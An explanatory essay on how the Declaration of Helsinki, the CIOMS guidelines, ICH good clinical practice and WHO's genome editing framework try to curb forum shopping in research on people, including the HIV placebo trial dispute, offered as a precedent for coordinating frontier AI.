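# International harmonization of research ethics standards as a coordination precedent for AI

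## Forum shopping in research and the bodies that set common standards

International harmonization of research ethics standards is the effort to make different countries' requirements for research on people similar enough that a study meeting one country's requirements largely meets the others'. Doctors' associations made the first lasting attempt in 1964, and drug regulators, pharmaceutical companies and the World Health Organization (WHO) have made further attempts since. Common standards protect study participants wherever they live. They also leave a researcher whom one country turns away with little to gain by trying another. This second effect makes the medical experience a possible precedent for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), whose developers can also choose where they work.

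Research crosses borders easily, but the rules governing it differ by country. The *International Compilation of Human Research Standards* (2024), from the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), lists more than 1,000 laws, regulations and guidelines across more than 130 countries. A study on people normally needs approval from an independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. A committee's refusal counts only where that committee has authority, so a researcher can submit the same protocol (the written study plan) to a committee in another country, which may take a different view or answer sooner.

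Some sponsors take trials to countries where ethics committees are more permissive. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, reports in *Clinical Trials in Developing Countries* that local committees in India, China, Argentina and Russia approve trials that Western European committees no longer accept. This shows that forum shopping is possible, but not how many studies involve it.

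### What counts as forum shopping

Forum shopping is choosing where to do research because the rules or reviewers there are more lenient. Moving for lower wages, for patients with the right disease or for a good laboratory is not forum shopping, though it can look identical from outside. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the sponsor (the company or institution that starts, pays for and is responsible for the trial) would still have gone if both countries had the same rules and equally strict reviewers. If so, leniency was not the reason for the move.

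An Indian trial of cervical cancer screening shows how hard it can be to tell whether funders chose a country for its lenient rules. The trial had US funders and a control group of women who got no screening, 254 of whom died of cervical cancer. The New Economy's *Medical research is conducted in developing countries to avoid ethics legislation* describes the design as one that would have been an ethical violation in the United States. But it also quotes Denny John, an evidence specialist in Delhi, on reasons to choose India that are unrelated to lenient rules, namely that trials cost less there and the population is large and varied. If the article is right about US rules, the funders could not have run that comparison at home. Their motive is still uncertain, because a trial of screening against no screening makes most sense where women do not get screened anyway.

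Counts of trials abroad are a poor measure of forum shopping because they don't show why companies moved. Medical Xpress' *Questions of ethics and quality cloud globalization of clinical trials* (2009) reports a warning from researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute that leading US drug companies were rapidly moving trials overseas, many of them to Eastern Europe and Asia, where participants were often poorer and less educated than American ones. Kevin Schulman, the senior author, added that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was never designed to oversee trials conducted this way. These are good reasons to worry, but they would apply equally if all the companies had moved only to save on salaries.

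The terms "risk havens" and "ethics dumping" overlap with forum shopping but differ from it. Lovell-Badge (2019), in *WHO expert advisory committee on developing global standards for governance and oversight*, used "risk havens" for countries with weaker regulation where researchers or companies locate work "for no reason other than to avoid regulation". This is narrower than forum shopping because leniency has to be the only motive, and real decisions usually have several. The European Commission coined "ethics dumping" in 2014, according to Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues. The TRUST project's *National and International Compliance Tools* (2017) applies it both to deliberate exploitation of people in other countries and to exploitation by researchers who know too little about ethics to notice. Researchers who exploit people unknowingly are not forum shopping, whereas a sponsor who moves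 between two rich countries to find an easier committee is, even though this is not ethics dumping in the usual sense.

### Four common standards

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets out ethical principles for medical research. The association, a federation of national doctors' organizations, adopted it in June 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. Although the association represents physicians, the Declaration states that everyone involved in medical research should uphold its principles. The Declaration is not binding under international law, but *Normative framework of informed consent in clinical research* reports that medical codes of ethics in Germany, Poland and Russia incorporate it, which makes it binding on doctors there.

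Ethical principles leave room for argument about particular cases. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a nongovernmental body founded in 1949 that works with WHO, published its first guidelines in 1982 to explain how universal principles should apply, especially in poor settings. The current version, *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), contains 25 guidelines, each with a detailed commentary. The guidelines assign duties to researchers, sponsors, ethics committees and health authorities, but CIOMS cannot compel any of them to comply.

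The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) has a narrower scope, the technical requirements for medicines, and stronger backing. Drug regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990, and ICH (2021) lists preventing unnecessary duplication among its purposes. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Its guideline E6 sets the standard for good clinical practice (GCP), which covers how trials are designed, run, recorded and reported so that participants are safe and the data are credible. Member regulators adopt ICH guidelines and "are expected to implement them", according to the European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration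 of Pharmaceuticals*, but the guidelines are not legally binding in themselves. No law enforced E6 when ICH finished the first version in 1996. *The importance of Good Clinical Practice guidelines* traces how later legislation made compliance a legal duty for trials of medicines in Britain and the EU.

WHO's instrument covers a single technology, human genome editing. The most contested form is heritable editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. WHO set up an expert committee in December 2018, weeks after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. WHO's *Human genome editing* records that the committee published a governance framework and recommendations in July 2021. The same work led to WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*, a public database of clinical trials that use these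 techniques, and the committee backed its pilot phase in August 2019. The framework advises those who govern the technology, while WHO asks researchers and clinics to declare their work in the registry. The committee called failure to register a "fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science", but its role was advisory, so this moral judgment carried no penalty.

### Committees, sponsors and marketing approval

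The Declaration's first major revision, in 1975, added ethics committees, according to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) describes an ethics committee as a body of medical and non-medical members that reviews the protocol, the suitability of the investigator and facilities, and the materials for obtaining participants' consent. The Declaration also allows a committee to monitor an ongoing study, suspend it or withdraw approval.

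CIOMS concedes that ethics committees generally have no authority to impose sanctions on researchers who ignore them. They can halt a study they approved earlier, and they must report serious or continuing violations to the sponsor and to institutional or government authorities, who may or may not act. A committee's main power is to refuse approval, and it can do so only within its jurisdiction, which may cover a single institution or every institution in a region.

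The sponsor of a trial, which can be an individual, a company or an institution, chooses the country where it takes place. Under the GCP guideline, the sponsor is responsible for initiating the trial, managing it and arranging its funding. For a drug company, the trial is a step towards marketing approval, which is a regulator's permission to sell the medicine in its territory, and the regulator decides largely on the trial data. A company can therefore avoid a strict ethics committee by running the trial abroad, but may still have to satisfy a strict regulator when it submits the results at home.

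Michael Carome told the Canadian Medical Association Journal (*Helsinki doctrine under review*, 2012) that companies ultimately look to the laws of the countries where they will seek approval. He said they have also tended to move research to settings where looser rules make it easier and perhaps cheaper.

### When a sponsor moves

A simple rule puts the two pressures together. It is an illustration of the logic, and its numbers are made up. A sponsor moves if

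(compliance cost at home − compliance cost away) − cost of moving > L

where L is the value the sponsor loses by moving, such as access to a market. Compliance cost means everything the rules and reviewers impose, including months of waiting.

A hypothetical drug company has compliance costs of 20 at home and 5 abroad, and moving costs 5, so it would save 10 by moving. If the home regulator accepts foreign data regardless of the standard of the study, the company loses none of its home market by moving (L is 0), so it leaves. If the regulator refuses the data, the company would lose a home market worth 90 to save 10, so it stays. If the other country instead adopts the same rules, compliance there also costs 20, and the company would spend 5 on moving without saving anything. It then stays even if L is 0.

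The last case goes further than necessary, because harmonization can remove the company's incentive to leave without making the rules identical. With L at 0, the company has no reason to leave once compliance elsewhere costs 15, since the remaining gap of 5 only covers the cost of moving. The rules can differ more when moving is more expensive.

The refusal case is also too simple, because a regulator can set an acceptance condition, under which it relies on foreign data only if the study met a stated standard. EU law has such a condition. SOMO explains that an applicant cannot legally rely on results from trials that fall short of the ethical requirements of GCP, wherever the trials took place. An effective acceptance condition stops forum shopping but still lets companies relocate for other reasons. A company can go abroad, spend 20 on compliance there and keep its home market, but it gains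 nothing from local leniency. It would move only for another reason, such as saving 12 on salaries, which more than covers the 5 that the move costs.

This works only if the regulator notices unethical trials. SOMO adds that the EU does not always follow its own rule, and cites earlier studies that found unethically designed trials in approved marketing applications. L is therefore better read as an expected loss, the value of the market multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the problem and refuses the data. The smaller the market, the more reliable inspection must be to deter a company. If the company saves 10 by moving its trial and risks a market worth 90, a chance above one in nine is enough to keep the trial at home. If the market were worth only 12, the regulator would have to catch more than 83% of cases.

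### What each instrument can change

Under this rule, there are four ways to discourage forum shopping: narrowing the gap between countries' rules, making it more expensive to move, increasing the loss that follows a move, and raising the expected loss by making hidden work more likely to be detected.

The Declaration and the CIOMS guidelines mainly try to narrow the gap between home and abroad. The World Medical Association insists that no national or international requirement should reduce the protections in the Declaration, and CIOMS wants standards for research with a foreign sponsor to be "no less stringent" than in the sponsor's own country. Both also call for ethics committees in the sponsoring country and the host country to review the same study. This double review is the cleverer measure, because a sponsor who goes abroad still faces the home committee. In the example, the cost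 of going abroad rises to at least 20 even if the host country changes nothing. But this works only if somebody makes the sponsor submit to the home committee, and neither organization can.

ICH also narrows the gap, for trials of medicines, but it makes trials easier to move. When regulators share a standard, a sponsor can use one protocol in several countries without redoing the work. This does no harm if reviewers everywhere apply the standard with equal care, but if a country adopts the text and applies it loosely, sponsors can easily move there for lenient review. SAHPRA, the South African medicines regulator, which joined ICH as a member in November 2025, acknowledges that success relies heavily on regulators' commitment to implement the guidelines at home. WHO's framework addresses the same weakness by urging help for places with little regulatory capacity. The PHG Foundation's *What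 does 'good governance' look like for genome editing?* counts this among the framework's strengths, because unregulated editing seems most likely to happen in such places.

None of the four bodies sets out to make relocating research more expensive. CIOMS comes closest, by asking sponsors who plan to work where ethics committees are missing or poorly trained to help set them up before the research begins, and to make every effort to provide any resulting product to the community that took part. These duties are meant to ensure fairness, but they also make relocation more expensive. A deliberate penalty on relocation would be hard to defend because it would apply equally to sponsors who move to find patients and those who move to find a pliable committee. CIOMS itself also warns that excluding groups from research can worsen health disparities.

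Regulators are responsible for increasing what sponsors lose by forum shopping, and the ICH guideline on good clinical practice (GCP) gives them a common basis for rejecting trial data. Its stated objective is a unified standard to help regulators accept one another's data. The guideline applies to trials that sponsors intend to submit to regulators, although others may follow its principles. A trial comparing screening with no screening, like the Indian one, need not lead to an application to sell a product, and without an application regulators cannot deny market access. For academic researchers, the World Medical Association tries to restrict publication instead. It holds that journals should not accept reports of research that breaches the Declaration of Helsinki, which matters a good deal to researchers whose careers depend on publishing.

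Registries can help detect forum shopping. The Declaration requires researchers to register a study in a public database before they recruit the first participant, CIOMS asks for much the same, and WHO's registry applies the same idea to genome editing. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that WHO's own committee thought making all studies public would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists, and warned that stem cell clinics had registered planned procedures as if they were properly sanctioned trials. A clinic that sells treatment directly to patients has no marketing approval to lose, and an entry in an official-looking database may bring it customers. The committee therefore asked WHO to make sure that an ethics committee had reviewed and approved every genome editing study in its database.

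## How the Declaration of Helsinki and the CIOMS guidelines take effect without legal force

Neither the World Medical Association (WMA) nor CIOMS can compel anyone, so their texts affect research only when someone with power over researchers adopts them. An ethics committee can refuse a protocol because it breaches the Declaration of Helsinki. A legislature can write the Declaration into law, a funder or a journal can insist on compliance, and drug regulators can include its principles in the GCP standard. The effect on forum shopping therefore depends on who has adopted the texts in the countries where a sponsor might move its research.

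### What the Declaration requires

The version of the Declaration that the WMA (2024) adopted in Helsinki sets four main duties. Researchers must explain the study to each potential participant in plain language, including its risks, its funding and any conflicts of interest, and may enrol people capable of consent only if they freely agree. An ethics committee with the authority to resist pressure from the researcher and the sponsor must approve the protocol before the study begins. The importance of the study's objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, and if the risks turn out to exceed the potential benefits, researchers must decide whether to continue, change or stop the study. Researchers must also register the study before they recruit anyone.

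The duty to weigh risks requires the most judgment, so committees that accept the Declaration's principles can still reach different decisions on the same protocol.

### Who puts the texts into force

Both documents take effect most directly through ethics committees, because committees decide on a study before anyone enrols. Rägo and Sawyer (2025) report in *Frameworks for Ethical Conduct in Clinical Trials and Health Research in Africa* that the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, presents the CIOMS guidelines as a standard in its guidance and tools. One of those tools is for accrediting ethics committees, so committees that want accreditation have a practical reason to apply the guidelines.

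National law can bind researchers to the Declaration regardless of their ethics committee's views. Medical codes in Germany, Poland and Russia bind doctors to it. In 2005, the European Commission went further with Directive 2005/28/EC, which required trials of medicines throughout the EU to follow the 1996 version of the Declaration. The directive covered companies as well as doctors, but it tied the law to a text that the WMA had already revised.

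Journals act after a study is finished. In *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2025), EASE, an association of science editors, endorses the 2024 version of the Declaration, including its rule that journals should refuse non-compliant research. Rejection hurts the researcher but comes too late to protect the study's participants.

Funders could have more influence, since they can withhold money before a study starts. The New World Encyclopedia's entry on the Declaration lists funders among those who use it to decide which research to support. But this channel has the weakest evidence, and a funder can just as easily support research that goes against the guidelines. The US government agreed to pay for a trial of hepatitis B vaccination in Guinea-Bissau that critics called unethical. This case is discussed further below, with the evidence on committees.

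The Declaration of Helsinki reaches drug companies mainly through good clinical practice (GCP) standards. The first principle of ICH's GCP guideline, E6, is that trials should follow the ethical principles that originate in the Declaration, so a company that follows E6 to satisfy a regulator also accepts the Declaration's basic duties, though not necessarily its exact wording. Similarly, WHO's guidance on best practices for clinical trials includes elements of CIOMS's work, according to CIOMS's *Newsletter 48* (2024).

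### The clause on lenient national rules

Since 1996, the WMA has substantially changed the meaning of a clause in the Declaration that bears directly on forum shopping. Forster, Emanuel and Grady (2001), bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, compared the 1996 and 2000 wordings. In 1996 the WMA still called the Declaration a set of recommendations, and reminded physicians that they remained responsible under "the laws of their own countries". This reminder was no help against a lenient law, because a doctor who complied with such a law had met the legal duty it described.

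In 2000 the WMA reversed the order of authority between the Declaration and national rules. Under the new wording, no national ethical, legal or regulatory requirement should reduce or eliminate the Declaration's protections, so researchers could no longer cite a lenient law as an excuse for weaker protections.

Forster and colleagues thought the WMA had overreached. In 1964, when most countries had no relevant laws, it could reasonably have claimed supreme authority. But by 2001 many countries had their own rules, and the WMA had not explained what researchers should do when those rules conflicted with the Declaration. They quoted Greg Koski, then head of the US Office for Human Research Protections, who did not expect his government to take the Declaration as "the literal basis for new regulations".

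A doctors' association cannot override a statute, but this is a smaller problem when researchers choose a country for its lenient laws. Such laws usually permit poor protection without requiring it, so a researcher can give participants everything in the Declaration of Helsinki and still obey the law. Conflicts arise mainly where national law forbids something the Declaration requires.

The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki left a gap by obliging physicians to consider the norms "in their own countries" along with international ones. If a foreign sponsor hired a local doctor to run its trial, the doctor's own country was the host country, so the doctor did not have to consider the norms of the sponsor's country. The 2024 version refers instead to the countries where the research originated and where it will take place. WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024),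 in which the drafting workgroup explains each change, describes this as a requirement to follow the norms of both, but the text only obliges researchers to "consider" them.

The 2024 text adds a firmer rule that committees in both the sponsoring and host countries must review research. The workgroup added it after participants at regional meetings asked for host countries to have a say too. Reiter's (2024) markup of the adopted text against the 2013 version shows that the WMA's General Assembly kept both changes.

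### How the WMA revised the Declaration in 2024

The WMA had handled the 2000 revision badly. According to Forster and colleagues, the four clinicians who drafted it came from richer countries and had no recognized expertise in bioethics or in conducting clinical research. The WMA then allowed only two weeks for comment on the final draft before voting on it. Forster and colleagues suspected that this haste explained some of the revision's imprecise and contradictory wording.

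The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki took 30 months. The council of the World Medical Association (WMA) set up a workgroup in April 2022 with representatives from 19 countries, and a smaller group within it drafted the text with advice from invited bioethicists. This account comes from *The Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* by Resneck (2024), who chaired the workgroup. The WMA names 18 of the 19 countries, including Bangladesh, Brazil, China and Nigeria. The workgroup was much wider than the group that drafted the 2000 text.

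The workgroup held eight regional meetings. Seven had themes: big data and AI in Tel Aviv, placebos in São Paulo, new trial designs in Copenhagen, public health emergencies in Tokyo, research in poor settings at the Vatican, community involvement and access to treatment after trials in Johannesburg, and vulnerable groups in Munich. The eighth, in Washington in August 2024, was held to consolidate the draft. Two public comment periods, one the previous winter and one that summer, drew comments from 110 partners, including the WMA's member associations.

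The comments changed the text. The workgroup first wanted to list "social value" among the purposes of medical research, but many commenters found the term vague, and Resneck adds that its meaning varied across cultures. The workgroup instead wrote that research should ultimately advance individual and public health.

Regulators took part in discussions about revising the Declaration of Helsinki but did not draft the text. In *FDA's Role in the Revision of the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), an interview with two senior FDA officials, Hilary Marston explains that the American Medical Association was "at the writing table" and the US government was not. The FDA joined after the first meeting and attended six of the eight. It argued that the old wording on vulnerable groups had made researchers too reluctant to enrol them, and the final text warns that excluding these groups can harm them.

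The FDA also objected to a new reference to the Declaration of Taipei, the WMA's text on health databases and biobanks, because the WMA had acknowledged that the text was outdated. The workgroup kept the reference because it saw growing risks in the large-scale collection of participants' data, and said that the WMA would update the Declaration of Taipei. In September 2026 the WMA (2026) was still holding expert meetings on that update.

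Consultation did not commit the FDA to anything either. Ann Meeker-O'Connell said the Declaration is not legally binding for research the FDA regulates and has no direct impact on the agency's authority. But she said its core ideas, such as informed consent and independent review, are reflected in the FDA's own regulations. The agency had stopped citing the Declaration in its rule on foreign trials before the revision.

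The most important change for sponsors is that the Declaration now covers organizations as well as physicians, as the WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) emphasizes. The 2013 version addressed physicians and only encouraged others to adopt its principles. Resneck concedes that some people question the WMA's authority over non-physicians.

Other changes affect what a study costs and how closely a committee can watch it:

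- Sponsors and researchers must arrange continued access for participants who still need a treatment that the trial found beneficial and reasonably safe. The 2013 version said only that they should, and exceptions now need a committee's approval.
- Ethics committees must have sufficient resources, knowledge of local circumstances and at least one member of the general public. Their right to suspend a study or withdraw approval is also new.
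- Researchers should involve participants and their communities before, during and after a study.
- The principles still apply during public health emergencies, and doctors must not use unproven treatments as a way around the protections for research participants.

Sources give different counts of the WMA's revisions to the Declaration. The WMA lists ten amendments, in 1975, 1983, 1989, 1996, 2000, 2002, 2004, 2008, 2013 and 2024, and the FDA interview also gives ten. The count is eight without the 2002 and 2004 amendments, in which the General Assembly only added notes of clarification.

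### What the CIOMS guidelines add

CIOMS started work on its guidelines with WHO in the late 1970s (CIOMS, 2016). It issued the first version in 1982, replaced it in 1993, and published revisions in 2002 and 2016. For the 2016 version, ten experts met ten times between 2012 and 2015 and published a draft for comment before CIOMS's General Assembly accepted the text. This account comes from Ehni and Wiesing (2017), in *Research ethics for a globalised world*, who call the result exemplary. They represented the WMA at the working group's meetings, so they were not outside observers.

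The Declaration requires only that a study's importance outweigh its risks. CIOMS mainly adds detail, setting out a two-step procedure. A committee first looks at each part of the study separately. A treatment that might benefit participants must be at least as advantageous as any established effective one. A procedure that cannot benefit them, such as a biopsy done only for research, is acceptable only if the study's social and scientific value justifies the procedure's risk. A sponsor therefore cannot use a new drug's potential benefits to justify an unrelated, dangerous procedure. The committee then adds up the risks of the whole study and weighs them against the potential benefits to participants and the study's social value.

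The first CIOMS guideline concerns social value, a term the WMA decided against using. Research has social value if it is likely to produce the knowledge or means needed to protect and promote people's health. This requires good science, but even a rigorous study has no social value if earlier research has already answered its question. Ehni and Wiesing argued in 2017 that the Declaration and the CIOMS guidelines take basically the same position on what justifies research but emphasize different concepts. The WMA's later decision to drop the term does little to weaken that argument.

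For research in poor settings, CIOMS adds two conditions. The research must respond to the health needs or priorities of the community where it takes place, and any resulting treatment should be reasonably available there afterwards. These conditions help distinguish legitimate relocation from forum shopping. A company testing a malaria drug where malaria is common can meet both, but a company would struggle to meet either if it chose a place for its quick approvals and planned to sell the drug only in rich countries. The Declaration has similar conditions for vulnerable groups, but its rule on access after a trial covers only the participants, whereas CIOMS extends the benefits to their communities. CIOMS also called for review in both the sponsor's country and the host country eight years before the WMA required approval in both.

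CIOMS shows no sign of revising the guidelines again. In mid-2025, according to its *Newsletter 50* (2025), it had four working groups, on AI in drug safety monitoring, the study of medicines' effects in large populations, safety reports during drug development, and training for health professionals. CIOMS's *Newsletter # 54* (2026) reports progress in a newer group on the long-term safety of medicines but mentions none on research ethics. The WMA had put the alignment of the CIOMS guidelines on the agenda of its Washington meeting, according to its *North American Regional Meeting on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), and Hans van Delden, who chaired the 2016 revision, was one of the speakers. Until CIOMS updates the guidelines, committees that use both texts are reading a 2016 commentary alongside a Declaration that has since changed.

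### How far laws and committees follow the texts

Some studies compare national law with the Declaration. *Helsinkio deklaracija ir jos nuostatų implementavimas į Lietuvos Respublikos teisės aktus*, a Lithuanian article from 2008, compared Lithuanian law with the 2000 version. The law matched most but not all of the principles, even though the country's statute on biomedical research ethics did not mention the Declaration's role. The comparison cannot show whether Lithuania took the principles from the Declaration or from EU law, or whether its ethics committees applied them.

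The figures for Africa are less encouraging. Rägo and Sawyer cite a 2021 study of 35 countries, in which 18 had legislation on the conduct of health research and 12 had none. Some of the existing laws were badly outdated or too narrow. A country without such a law may still have working ethics committees, so the 12 are not necessarily lenient. But they matter more than the 18 for forum shopping, because a sponsor needs only one country with weak rules. Adoption of the texts could therefore spread for years without much hindering a sponsor determined to find one.

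Good laws do not guarantee good review either. Rägo and Sawyer also describe a 2017 study of Egypt, Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe, which found that oversight bodies lacked money and staff, several bodies were involved in approving the same trials, and some doctors earned substantial sums for recruiting participants. None of this work tests whether committees decide differently because of the Declaration or the CIOMS guidelines. That would require comparing a committee's decisions on similar protocols before and after it adopted either document.

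The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau shows how approval in two countries can work. allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Cancels Controversial US-Funded Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial on Newborns* (2026) reports that the researchers planned to enrol 14,000 newborns and vaccinate only half of them at birth, although WHO recommends the vaccine. The *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) records that Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee approved the study in November 2025. In July 2026 the committee approved a revised version, which added a placebo and screening of mothers for hepatitis B and HIV. An ethics committee at the University of Southern Denmark then gave a positive assessment in September. But the university's executive board had decided in April that this committee's assessments were only advisory, and a dean gave the formal approval in October.

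On paper this comes close to what the 2024 Declaration requires, since committees in two countries supported the study, but the Danish committee could not have blocked it. Denmark may not even count as the sponsoring country, because the money came from the United States and the Declaration does not define the term. Neither committee stopped the trial. Guinea-Bissau's health minister denied in October that he had authorized it, as The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Denies US$1.6m Vaccine Trial* (2026) reported, and by early November the country had cancelled it after international criticism. Whether the committees or the critics were right about the trial's design is disputed.

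### Do soft texts change only the language?

A sceptic could conclude that texts without legal force change what people write but not what they do. When the WMA replaced "subjects" with "participants" throughout the Declaration in 2024, no sponsor had to treat anyone differently. Rägo, CIOMS's secretary-general, and Sawyer come close to conceding the point when they argue that African participants have received poor protection because people failed to apply the existing principles, not because the principles were inadequate. This is a good defence of the wording, but it also means that good wording was not enough to protect those participants.

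It is hard to tell how much the Declaration contributed even to its most obvious success, the spread of ethics committees. They were added to the Declaration in 1975 and are now a routine part of research in much of the world. But the US Congress had already required them in 1974 for research with federal health funding, so the Declaration may have helped to spread a practice that governments were beginning to adopt anyway.

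The Declaration of Helsinki is not legally binding, yet it has reached researchers in three large countries that stayed out of a binding treaty covering much of the same ground. That treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, came into force in December 1999 and binds the states that ratify it. Like the Declaration, it covers consent, independent review and the priority of participants' welfare over the interests of science. Lehtonen (2014), comparing the two texts, pointed out that Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom had still not signed the Convention fifteen years later. But German and Russian medical codes bind doctors to the Declaration, and British law requires trials of medicines to follow good clinical practice (GCP), which draws on the Declaration.

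Nonbinding texts change more than language, at least where a legislature, regulator or professional body has given them force. But the Declaration of Helsinki spread partly because each body could choose which version to adopt and how much of it to enforce. That freedom preserves some of the differences between countries that forum shoppers exploit.

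## The placebo dispute and the split between versions of the Declaration

The FDA was the most powerful regulator to rely on the WMA's Declaration of Helsinki, but it split with the WMA over what researchers owe to a control group, the participants in a trial who do not receive the treatment under test. In the 1990s, researchers gave placebos to some pregnant women with HIV even though an effective drug existed. The WMA responded in 2000 by tightening its rule on placebos. The FDA rejected the new rule, and in 2008 it removed the Declaration from its regulation on foreign drug trials.

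### The trials to prevent mother-to-child transmission of HIV

In April 1991, researchers in the United States and France began testing whether the drug AZT could stop women with HIV from infecting their babies. The trial, known as Protocol 076, compared AZT with a placebo. Women in the AZT group took the drug by mouth during pregnancy and intravenously during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. At the first interim check, in December 1993, the benefit was so clear that the researchers stopped the trial and offered AZT to everyone in it. In later figures, 22.6% of babies in the placebo group were infected, compared with 7.6% in the AZT group.

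Most women with HIV lived in countries that could not afford this regimen, so researchers began testing simpler alternatives there, including shorter courses of AZT, vitamin A and vaginal washes. In 1997 the US consumer group Public Citizen asked the US health secretary to intervene. Its *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos* identified 15 trials in poorer countries in which some or all of the women got no proven treatment. The US government funded nine of them, seven through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and two through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

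Public Citizen estimated that the 15 trials would lead to 1,504 preventable infections. It multiplied the 10,028 women without proven treatment by 15%, the difference in infection rates between the two groups in Protocol 076. This assumes that none of the alternative treatments being tested worked. Counting only the women on placebo gives 714 infections. Both figures compare the trials with ones that gave every woman proven treatment. Without any trials, hardly any of the women would have received AZT.

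The critics' argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Protocol 076 had shown that AZT prevents about two-thirds of infections.
2. The Declaration assured every patient in a study, including those in a control group, of the "best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method", and it applied to doctors everywhere.
3. Researchers could provide AZT within a trial. It cost $614 to $895 per woman, the manufacturer had usually supplied it free, and an NIH-funded trial in Thailand gave it to all participants.
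4. Researchers could compare a cheaper regimen with the full one, so they did not need a placebo group.
5. Giving women a placebo was therefore unethical.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the NIH and the CDC, defended the trials. Their case, with points that other defenders added, was:

1. The full regimen was too expensive for the host countries and required more medical monitoring than they could provide, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?* summarizes.
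2. Standard care at the study sites included no drug to prevent transmission, according to a statement by the two directors that Angell (1997), in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, quotes. Women on placebo therefore lost nothing that they would have received outside the trial.
3. The host countries needed to know whether a cheaper regimen was safe and better than nothing. Varmus and Satcher (1997), in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*, argued that placebo groups give definitive answers about this in the place where the study is done.
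4. A comparison with the full regimen would take more time and money, and could lead researchers to reject a useful treatment because it fell short of Protocol 076. *It is not just about “the trial”* gives this as the main reason for the design.
5. Using a placebo was therefore justified.

To illustrate the defenders' fourth point, suppose 24% of babies become infected without treatment, 14% with a short course and 8% with the full regimen. A trial against placebo would show that the short course prevents ten infections per 100 births. If the trial instead compared it with the full regimen, the short course would look like a failure, with six more infections per 100 births. Critics could answer that researchers already knew the infection rate without treatment, but Public Citizen's own letter gave a range of 13% to 48%. A 14% rate on the short course could therefore be a large improvement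 in one place and no improvement in another.

The defenders had the stronger scientific argument, at least where a country needed a quick answer. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the placebo groups helped researchers learn sooner that a short course of AZT worked, and *Trials on Trial* reports that the CDC then stopped a placebo-controlled trial in Thailand. But the scientific argument did not settle what researchers owed the women in the meantime. The two sides disagreed about whether a control group is entitled to the care it would have had anyway or to the best care the sponsor can provide.

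The Declaration could not settle the placebo dispute because each side could cite a clause in its favor. Critics could point to the one on the best proven method, and defenders to one that allowed research if its importance was in proportion to the risk.

Ethics committees did not stop the trials either. As far as Public Citizen knew, most had passed review both in the host country and in the West, the double review that the WMA now requires. Defenders argued that because African and Asian committees had approved the trials, Americans should not dictate the answer. Public Citizen replied that committee members in poor countries were mostly researchers, who were richer than the participants and could gain prestige from international studies.

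It is also unclear whether this was forum shopping. Public Citizen argued that researchers preferred poor countries because they could leave women untreated there, which made differences between groups easier to detect. They could not have left women untreated in the United States, where both trials then under way gave all participants anti-HIV drugs. But researchers also had an obvious reason to test a cheap regimen for poor countries in those countries.

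### Paragraphs 29 and 30

Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in the Lancet Responding to an Article on HIV/AIDS Prevention Trials*, warned of attempts to weaken both the Declaration of Helsinki and the CIOMS guidelines, but the version of the Declaration that the WMA adopted in October 2000 was stricter.

Paragraph 29 required researchers to test a new method against the "best current prophylactic, diagnostic, and therapeutic methods". They could use a placebo, or no treatment, only where no proven method existed. The word "prophylactic" extended the rule to prevention, which the old clause had not mentioned and which was the purpose of the HIV trials. Paragraph 30 added that, after the study, every participant should be assured of access to the best methods it had identified. This addressed another of Public Citizen's complaints, that women in poor countries might never benefit from what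 researchers learned by studying them.

The new wording still left out the most important detail, which was whether "best current" meant the best in the world or the best available locally. Forster and colleagues noted that the WMA's secretary general had publicly suggested it meant the best in the world, but this was not in the text. They also pointed out that paragraph 29, read literally, ruled out harmless designs, such as giving everyone the standard treatment and adding either a new drug or a placebo. Paragraph 30 did not make clear who had to provide the treatment.

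Their main objection to paragraph 29 concerned justice. They argued that societies have limited money for health care and must choose what to provide, so people are not entitled to every effective treatment. If patients have no right to a treatment, a researcher who gives them a placebo instead does not violate their rights. This is a serious argument, although it came from staff of the NIH, which had funded seven of the disputed trials. It establishes what a government owes its citizens more clearly than what a rich sponsor owes the people it recruits. *Revising the Declaration of Helsinki* (Kao, 2001) gives the reply from supporters of a universal standard, which is that "better something than nothing" puts society's interests before the participant's.

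Researchers in poorer countries were on both sides. Local committees had approved the HIV trials, but Dirceu Greco, an infectious disease specialist in Brazil, defended the 2000 wording with Public Citizen's Peter Lurie. In *U.S. Exceptionalism Comes to Research Ethics* (Public Citizen, 2005), they accused the US health department and the FDA of leading the campaign against both paragraphs. They wrote that the FDA objected to paragraph 29 because it prevented the use of placebos even for minor conditions.

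The WMA gave way within a year. The World Medical Association's *WMA Clarifies Its Ethical Guidance On The Use Of Placebo-Controlled Trials* announced a note of clarification from its council in 2001. The note allowed placebos despite a proven treatment if there was a compelling methodological need, or if the condition was minor and participants on placebo faced no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Because either justification was enough, a sponsor with a strong methodological reason could use a placebo even for a deadly disease, which is close to what defenders of the HIV trials had wanted. Lurie and Greco believed that the FDA had forced the note through.

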